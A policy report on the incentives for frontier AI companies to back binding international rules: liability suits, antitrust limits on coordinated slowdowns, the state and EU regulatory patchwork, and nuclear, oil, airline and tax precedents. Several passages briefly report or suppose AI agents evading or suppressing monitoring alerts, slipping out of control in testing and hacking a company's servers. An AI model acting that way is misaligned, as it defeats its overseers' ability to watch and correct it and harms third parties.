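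In the simple model, capping legal claims makes a treaty more valuable to the company. If the company in the starting case also faces a 10% chance of claims worth 60, the expected cost of 6 lowers its value to 94 with no rule, 74 under the treaty and 44 under the domestic law. The threshold stays at 0.40 because all three values fall equally. If the treaty caps claims at 20, the expected cost under it falls to 2, which raises the company's value under the treaty (VR) to 78 and lowers the threshold to 0.32. If the treaty capped claims but didn't limit training, the company would be worth 98 under it, compared with 94 under no rule, and would prefer the treaty even without any regulatory threat.

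### What AI companies face now

California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to the concerns behind an international rule, because it is about how the company trains and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are therefore a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

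In its suit against OpenAI, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that the company then answered subpoenas mostly with public material (Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

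Nuisance law is unpredictable. Three former makers of lead paint paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California nuisance case, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids. OpenAI is also losing money, so it may have few profits to surrender. The court order could matter more, because it would bind OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab has, and offered to work with Bonta on standards for the whole industry. A company that fears an order against itself alone has a reason to want rules that also bind its competitors, though a national law would achieve that within the United States.

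Florida sued OpenAI and Altman earlier, on June 1, over harm to ChatGPT's users. The state's Department of Legal Affairs wants a court to stop the practices it objects to and to hold Altman personally liable. It is also seeking damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The maximum penalty would depend on how a court counts violations, ranging from $10 million for a thousand to $10 billion for a million.

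The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the two product liability counts as the most consequential of the lawsuit's ten. If ChatGPT is legally a product, a plaintiff can win by proving that it was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against another chatbot company, Character.AI. The company and Google settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is legally a product.

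Individuals have brought similar suits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a 2026 case in which a plaintiff called Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions. Doe wants punitive damages and an order to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy. These suits could lead companies to redesign chatbots, but they give companies little reason to want limits on training, since the harm came from products already on sale.

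The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

In Europe, a revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, and a developer is not liable for a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement. The directive therefore makes compliance valuable, as the theory predicts. Member states can also no longer cap a producer's total liability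 for injuries from one defect at €70 million. The directive compensates only people, not businesses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is the company's largest known settlement, and it is unrelated to safety. The amount equals about eight days of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Legal claims would have to grow much larger to change a leading company's view of a treaty.

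### What insurers will not cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to leave AI liabilities out of some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use such exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but those businesses may ask the developer to bear the risk instead.

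Insurers worry most about many losses at once. They can pay for one large accident, but a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from an attack by AI agents.

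### Nuclear power and a cap on claims

American companies that wanted to build reactors in the 1950s had the same difficulty. Insurers pooled their resources and offered $60 million of cover per reactor. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a very bad accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, so the insurance would also have covered less than 1% of it. Industry spokesmen told Congress that companies would withdraw unless a law limited their liability.

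Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the insurance, for a total of $560 million, and the act capped all claims from one accident at that total, which was 8% of the worst damage estimate. Congress has renewed the act several times. Reactor operators now fund nearly all of the compensation, up to about $16 billion.

Manufacturers also wanted to sell reactors abroad, where the American cap would not protect them from accident victims' claims. They pressed for rules that would send every claim to the plant's operator, a method called channeling. Western European governments agreed to this in the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 offered similar terms to the rest of the world. Under both, the operator must carry insurance, pays even if it was not at fault, and can be sued in only one country's courts.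 The Paris Convention normally capped claims at about $15 million, and the Vienna Convention let states set a cap as low as $5 million.

Suppliers got nearly everything they wanted, and operators accepted strict liability in return for a low cap on the amount. Victims got a simpler claim but not much money. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention, and it paid no compensation to other countries after Chernobyl. Governments later raised the caps substantially.

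In AI, the closest equivalent to a reactor's supplier might be Nvidia or a cloud provider, and the operator would be the frontier company. Channeling liability to the operator would then protect the supplier and leave OpenAI or Anthropic to pay. Frontier companies might prefer to be treated as suppliers, with claims going to the businesses that use their models, so a liability treaty would divide the industry over who should pay.

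### Oil tankers and the companies' own scheme

After the *Torrey Canyon* spill of 1967, the ship's owners asked an American court to limit their liability to $50, the value of the ship's one surviving lifeboat. The oil companies' voluntary scheme of January 1969 offered governments up to $100 per ton of a ship's size, capped at $10 million, but private victims such as hotels and fishermen could not claim.

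Many shipping interests wanted the treaty to follow the scheme and excuse owners who were not at fault. The convention of that November excused them only in a few cases, such as war, and let private victims claim. It also required insurance for larger cargoes. But it capped liability at only about $134 per ton, up to a maximum of roughly $14 million. That was close to what insurers thought they could cover. Shipowners objected to paying for damage from someone else's oil, so a second treaty in 1971 set up a fund that oil importers pay into.

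| Rule | What industry sought | What it got | Limit on the activity itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Protection from claims above its insurance | A cap of $560 million, with the government paying most of it | None |
| Paris and Vienna conventions, 1960 and 1963 | Freedom for suppliers from foreign lawsuits | Claims against operators only, with low caps | None |
| Tanker owners' scheme, 1969 | An alternative to separate national laws | A treaty ten months later | None |
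| Oil pollution convention, 1969 | Liability only for fault, with a cap | Liability without fault, with a somewhat higher cap | None |

All these rules determine who pays and how much, but none of them limits how many reactors a country may build or how much oil a tanker may carry. The preamble to the Paris Convention states that compensation should not hinder the development of nuclear energy. Reactor licensing and tanker construction standards came from other laws and treaties. Companies that have to pay for accidents may take more care, and their insurers may inspect them, but a cap on liability weakens both effects because someone else bears the damage above it.

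An AI treaty of this kind could meet the definition of a binding international rule and still allow training at full speed. Frontier companies might support it sooner than any other treaty, but their support would be weak evidence that they would accept limits on training speed.

A cap also works only in countries that have joined the treaty. After the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, French claimants sued the oil company in Chicago because the United States had not joined the 1969 convention. They eventually won about $200 million. Most of the large claims against AI companies are in American courts, so a liability treaty would give those companies little protection unless the United States joined.

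### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts might well treat an agreed pause this way. Even if a court did weigh benefits, it might refuse to count safety, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

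The antitrust risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each lab decides alone, there is no agreement and little to sue over. A formal commitment among labs carries the most risk. The risk falls in between if each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would tell labs when to stop. But Felstead points out that the features a pause needs to work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. Companies in an assurance game need those features before they can trust one another.

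Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in federal court in California on September 18. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

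Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, since none of the executives promised a particular delay. Joint limits of the kind Amodei wanted would be much stronger evidence. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where 20 million people each paid $240 a year and a court found that a slowdown had cost them 5% of that, their losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. A potential liability of that size would worry a company's lawyers.

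Officials can also use antitrust law against cooperation they dislike. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated them for several months before dropping the matter.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. They may have had different work in mind, since discussing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates.

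AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

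Some senators were more receptive. Earlier in the year they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill, which was still subject to further negotiations (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to protect cooperation on AI security risks. Congress had passed no exemption by early December.

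For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed to the long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the best policy was for government to regulate AI in advance, because major developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public.

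Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests. He is probably right about shared testing and incident reports. But a letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

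Felstead explains that a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a mandate is not a conspiracy. American companies can also lobby for such a law together, though they take a serious risk if they agree on a binding rule among themselves. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the aim is to hurt competitors, and the subscribers say they do not object to it.

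Antitrust risk gives frontier AI companies a reason to want national law and, for agreements that cross borders, a treaty. An American antitrust waiver would not apply in Europe, where the European Commission can fine companies for agreements that affect the EU market. It would also do little for a Chinese developer worried about its own government. Anthropic's conditions for a pause require labs in several countries to stop together, and only governments could make such an arrangement lawful everywhere.

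### A national shield instead of a treaty

Companies could get most of this protection from domestic law. Price-Anderson protected American reactor builders without a treaty, and they needed conventions only for their business abroad. A domestic AI liability shield would have a similar effect. In the example above, a national law that capped claims at 20 in every future would raise V0 to 98 and the threshold back to 0.40, so the treaty's own cap would no longer give it an advantage.

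OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that under the White House accord, the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. A statute could give that body's decisions some protection from antitrust suits.

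In November the task force behind the accord urged agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of Emergent, a software company. Companies have reason to want such limits, because Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

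A general liability shield looks less likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold developers liable for what they build. He said the labs wanted a liability waiver in return for slowing down, although the waiver in Amodei's essay covered safety conversations between companies, not harm to the public. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents.

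The lack of a shield doesn't make a treaty easier to get. An administration that refuses companies a waiver is unlikely to negotiate a treaty that contains one, and two thirds of the Senate would usually have to approve it. If officials became more sympathetic, companies would probably ask for the national shield first.

### Liability and antitrust in DuPont's decision

There is little evidence that liability influenced DuPont in 1986. The lawsuit that mattered was NRDC's suit against the EPA, which sought regulation rather than money. Someone with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that ozone loss had caused it, or to show whose CFCs were responsible.

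DuPont's managers may still have thought about future lawsuits, though this is an inference. Asbestos lawsuits had driven the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982. California's highest court had ruled in 1980 that makers of a harmful drug could owe damages in proportion to their market share when victims could not identify which company had made it, and DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity. After its own scientists' warning in June 1986, DuPont would also have found it harder to claim ignorance.

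The evidence on antitrust is no better, although DuPont knew that private agreements were legally risky. In 1951 an American court found that DuPont and ICI had illegally divided world chemical markets. If the two companies had agreed in 1986 to freeze CFC production, they would again have been limiting output together. The Montreal Protocol required governments to limit production, and the EPA divided American production among the companies by law. DuPont and its rivals cooperated directly on a narrower task, testing whether CFC substitutes were toxic.

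## One global standard in place of many national ones

AI companies that operate in many countries often complain about a "patchwork" of laws and ask for one standard instead. They may dislike the cost of complying with many different rules, and they may also fear that a strict rule at home will let foreign rivals undercut them. Only that fear gives a company much reason to accept a binding international rule.

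### Duplicate rules and one-sided rules

Duplication costs money even when each law is mild and every rival has to obey it. A company has to file similar reports with several offices and pay lawyers to compare definitions. If each set of rules costs a frontier company $5 million a year, twenty sets would cost $100 million, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Any common standard, however weak, would save most of this money, so a company that worries only about duplication should ask for the mildest standard it can get.

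One strict law at home is enough to put an AI company at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, even if no other country regulates AI. A common standard solves this problem only if it binds those rivals and somebody checks that they comply.

Whether a law binds foreign rivals depends on what it regulates. A law on sales covers everyone who sells in that market, so the European Union's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that sell there as well as European ones. A limit on training reaches only the developers that a government can inspect and punish. An American limit would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not a company training its models in China.

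In the simple model, duplication matters little by comparison. If a patchwork of national rules adds a cost of 2 for the company in the starting case, and a treaty would remove that cost, the company prefers the treaty once a strict domestic law is more than 36% likely, instead of 40%. If the treaty only adds another set of duties, it loses this small advantage.

### The rules at the end of 2026

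Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, assess each new model for catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents. They must also send the state a quarterly assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its sponsors wanted a tougher law, but Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless they adopted California's text. The compromise replaced much of their bill with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an enforcement office funded by developer fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark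 AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Illinois also has its own frontier AI law.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must normally assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter.

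China regulates AI services more than model training. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated material. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so these rules add almost nothing to their costs.

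| Rule | When it applies | Power to keep a model off the market | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Since January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | From January 2027 | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, frontier duties | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
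| Chinese rules on generative AI | Since August 2023 | Regulators can stop a public service | Depends on the law broken |

At its current rate, 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The European law is therefore the only one in the table that could both cost a leading American company a large sum and take its product off a market it serves.

### Attempts to override state laws

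Congress could replace the American part of the patchwork by preempting state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried an executive order instead, telling the Justice Department to sue states and threatening some of their broadband funding. The order also called for a "uniform Federal policy framework for AI" that would preempt conflicting state laws (quoted in EducationCounsel 2025). An order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month despite the threats, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes.

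In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a draft bill that would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would still have enforced the new national standards, Roll Call (2026) reports. After seven weeks of criticism, the sponsors narrowed the draft's preemption of state law and introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. The act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases.

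The Senate's version may be stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to override state AI laws. The bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

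Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. By early December, Congress had still passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor a Senate bill.

### One incident under several laws

A hypothetical incident shows how much these laws differ. Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, a company finds signs that agents it was testing evaded its monitoring and broke into the servers of a business in Frankfurt. Its engineers confirm this on Friday. Nobody is hurt, and the agents are no longer running. The company sells the same model in the United States and Europe and has signed the European code.

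| Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Thursday, January 14 |
| EU AI Office, under the code | Awareness that the model was probably involved in a serious cyberattack | 5 days | Saturday, January 16 |
| California | Discovery of an incident that has definitely occurred | 15 days | Saturday, January 30 |

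California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, according to the list reprinted by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The European code requires more information, including who was harmed, what chain of events led to the harm, and how the company has responded. It also requires follow-up reports.

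The company could write a short report by Thursday, send it to both states and expand it for Brussels by Saturday. The deadlines don't conflict, because a report that is early enough for New York is early enough for the others. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains the different triggers behind New York's and California's dates. A company that reports a suspicion may turn out to be wrong, or may give material to someone who later sues it. But these risks come from New York's rule, and a single world standard with the same trigger would not remove them.

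The laws also cover different events. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that developers must report, including loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and models that deliberately evade safeguards. If the agents had done little damage and had not evaded the company's safeguards, California might not require a report, while the European code still could. If they were still active and threatened lives, California's deadline would shrink to 24 hours, the shortest of the three.

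Releasing a model involves similar repetition. Frontier companies already publish system cards, long reports on a model's abilities and risks, with most new models. California lets a developer put the required information in a larger document such as a system card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out.

Laws conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking another. In June, the Trump administration made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, so a longer ban could have forced Anthropic to disobey either the administration or the Commission. A Chinese developer selling in Europe might have a similar problem, because China's data security law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval. Only governments can resolve such conflicts. Because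 the conflicts arise from national security and secrecy, a common form for incident reports would not remove them.

Duplicate national rules would also burden companies much more if many governments could block models. Suppose five important markets each require a license, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing one. The chance that at least one refuses is about 41%. A single license recognized by all five would reduce this to 10%. Companies would then have a much stronger reason to want a common standard than they do today, when most of their duties involve disclosure.

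### What the companies ask for

The leading American companies mostly want the US government to set the standard. Over five weeks in June and July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier models. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) finds that all three wanted independent tests before release and one body to set the standards. Each preferred American leadership to differing state laws or rival national rules.

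OpenAI and Amodei differ over state laws. OpenAI asked for relief from them in 2025, which would reduce duplication. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Rules could then still vary by state, so his request is hard to explain as an attempt to reduce paperwork. When he called for common standards among democracies in June, he argued mainly that they would make the rules more effective, and mentioned only in passing that they would be "less burdensome to industry".

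On June 17 the three executives attended a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites reports that they proposed a U.S.-led coalition excluding China, which it compares to a NATO for AI. Amodei suggested cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards.

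Leaving China out makes sense if the companies wanted export controls to hold China back and one set of rules for the markets they serve, but makes little sense if they wanted a treaty to stop Chinese developers from undercutting them. European governments had their own reason for caution, since Washington had cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's new models days earlier.

The most developed plan, which doesn't need governments, is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to start by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

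The AI authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The idea came from Hassabis, who expected companies to provide most of the money. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine its members and expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. But reports on the AI authority do not describe any enforcement powers, so for now it belongs among voluntary standards.

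The authority could still save companies some work if governments accepted its certificates in place of their own tests. If they did not, it would add one more set of procedures. Smaller developers may also distrust it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the leading labs writing them.

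### The Manchester Compact

The proposal with the widest reach came from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who said on November 30 that he wanted the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

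Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the speech, and Hassabis endorsed the principle of human control on the day itself. Burnham also cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

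Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, with the leaders' summit in November. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, so his institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But G20 agreements are normally political commitments that no court can enforce, and Burnham has not said that the compact would be different. Since the compact contains no threshold, license or penalty, Hassabis could endorse it without accepting any specific burden on Google. It would also not replace any existing law unless governments also agreed to accept one another's test results.

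### Airlines and the European carbon charge

Airlines have gone further than AI companies in backing a global rule. In 2008 the EU decided to bring aviation into its emissions trading system, which makes companies hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 2012, the law covered every flight into or out of the EU, including the part outside European airspace. Foreign airlines had to comply too, although they would receive most of their permits free at first.

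American airlines challenged the law and lost at the EU's highest court in December 2011. Two months later China forbade its airlines to take part without permission. Congress also passed a law that let the US government forbid American airlines to take part. An airline could therefore have had to break either European law or its own country's. In November 2012 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents, to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, time to agree on a global scheme.

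The airlines' trade association, IATA, endorsed a single global scheme in June 2013, arguing that a patchwork of national charges would cost more and distort competition. ICAO's members adopted the scheme, known as CORSIA, in October 2016, with the industry's support.

CORSIA is much milder than a cap on emissions. It lets planes emit more each year, but airlines pay for cuts elsewhere, through forest protection for example, to offset international aviation's emissions above a baseline. If the industry emitted 120 million tonnes against a baseline of 100 million, each airline would offset about 17% of its emissions. ICAO expected the offsets to cost airlines 0.2% to 0.6% of their revenue from international flights in 2025.

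Joining is also voluntary for states until 2027, and the scheme leaves out domestic flights. Airlines owed no offsets for 2021 to 2023 because the pandemic kept emissions below the baseline. The EU continued to exempt most long-haul flights from its own charge. Airlines got a single international scheme that was weaker than the European law they had feared.

### Technology companies and digital taxes

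Technology companies later backed an international tax deal for similar reasons. Many governments thought companies such as Google and Facebook paid too little tax where their users lived. In 2019 France imposed a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from certain digital services, and Britain, Italy and Spain introduced similar taxes. These fell mostly on American companies, and because they applied to revenue rather than profit, a company could owe tax on a service that lost money.

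The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was already running negotiations on a common system. In February 2020 Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook accepted that it might have to pay more tax, and in different places, under new global rules. Google and Amazon also welcomed the outline that the G7 agreed in June 2021. That October, 136 countries endorsed a two-part deal.

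One part of the deal would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits where their customers were, and would end the national digital taxes. For example, a company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit would have €20 billion of profit above a 10% margin. Countries where it had customers could tax a quarter of that, or €5 billion. The company's home country was supposed to give relief for profits taxed elsewhere, so the company would not be taxed twice on that €5 billion. The other part set a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals of every kind.

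The part of the deal that mattered most to technology companies needed a new treaty. Negotiators published a text in 2023 but missed their mid-2024 deadline to open it for signature, and France and Britain kept their own digital services taxes. Dozens of countries put the minimum tax into law, but Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States. A year later the other participants agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of the minimum tax's main parts.

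Meanwhile, US trade pressure offered companies another way to fight foreign rules. Canada agreed to drop its digital tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. An AI company that dislikes a European rule could similarly ask the US government to threaten tariffs.

| | Airlines | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| National or regional rule | EU carbon charge on foreign flights, from 2012 | Digital taxes in France and elsewhere, from 2019 |
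| What companies backed | One global offset scheme | A common system for taxing profits |
| International result | CORSIA, adopted in 2016 | A political deal in 2021; the treaty on digital profits stalled |
| Strictness | Low: airlines offset growth and may keep emitting | Moderate on paper: a new division of taxing rights and a 15% minimum |
| What happened to the earlier rule | The EU suspended it for most long-haul flights | Most of the taxes survived at first; Canada dropped its own |

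In both cases, companies backed a global rule to replace charges that an important foreign market had begun to impose on them, and neither deal limited their growth. These precedents suggest that a patchwork of national rules can lead companies to favor international rules, but they don't show that it can lead companies to accept strict ones. Frontier AI companies might well endorse a treaty on common tests and incident reports while opposing one that slowed down training.

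### Ways to avoid a treaty

Federal preemption would remove much of the duplication, because several of the overlapping laws come from US states. State laws are also becoming more alike without action from Congress. New York, for example, used California's wording. California's SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. With a preemptive federal law in place, a company like Anthropic would mainly have to reconcile US federal rules with the EU's.

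But Congress may not pass one soon. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written before the midterm elections, said Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster and would most likely fail. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

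If Congress replaced several disclosure laws with one that let officials stop training, American companies would have less paperwork but a stronger reason to want Chinese rivals bound by international rules. Amodei's November plan would give officials that power, while the Senate draft reportedly gives them power only over releases.

Companies can also adopt the strictest large market's rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rule is European. In the invented incident, the company could report every suspicion to every regulator within 72 hours and ignore the differences between their rules. This works well for reports and tests, because doing them once is cheaper than doing them differently in each place. But a company that obeyed one country's limit on capability everywhere would lose customers in other countries to rivals that did not.

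A company can also withhold products from a market with strict rules. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation there. This is practical if only one market has strict rules. If most large markets adopted them, the company would have few others to sell in, and a common rule would become more attractive.

The attitude of the US government may matter more than any of these options. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reports, and his administration rejects global regulation. In the starting case, a company prefers a treaty only once it thinks a strict domestic law is 40% likely, so a company that puts the chance at 20% would not want one. It can still complain about the patchwork, but preemption or trade pressure on Europe is an easier remedy than a treaty.

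Washington's opposition has limits, however. The administration has restricted particular models under export controls, and the Senate's negotiators include the Republican majority leader. The president also cannot stop the EU from enforcing its law, although he can retaliate if it does. A strict American rule is probably more likely than his speeches suggest, but still too unlikely or too far off to make the companies favor binding international rules by itself.

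### DuPont and the fear of a one-sided rule

DuPont had little reason to complain about duplicate national rules in 1986. Several countries had banned aerosol propellants, but the bans were simple, and obeying one did not make it harder to obey another. DuPont's problem was that EPA might restrict only American producers, who had already lost ground to European rivals after the U.S. aerosol ban.

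Of the conditions that might lead AI companies to favor binding international rules, the fear of a strict national rule that doesn't bind foreign rivals is therefore the closest to DuPont's position. That fear explains why DuPont asked for a treaty when a lighter American rule would have been simpler. A serious incident or a company's own evidence of danger can increase the fear, but neither makes an international rule better than a national one unless foreign rivals would otherwise be unregulated.

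AI companies facing a patchwork of laws are much less like DuPont than like the airlines and technology companies, which wanted one predictable rule and got mild or incomplete ones. The federal pacing law that could put Anthropic or OpenAI in DuPont's position is still a proposal.

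## How early each condition would show

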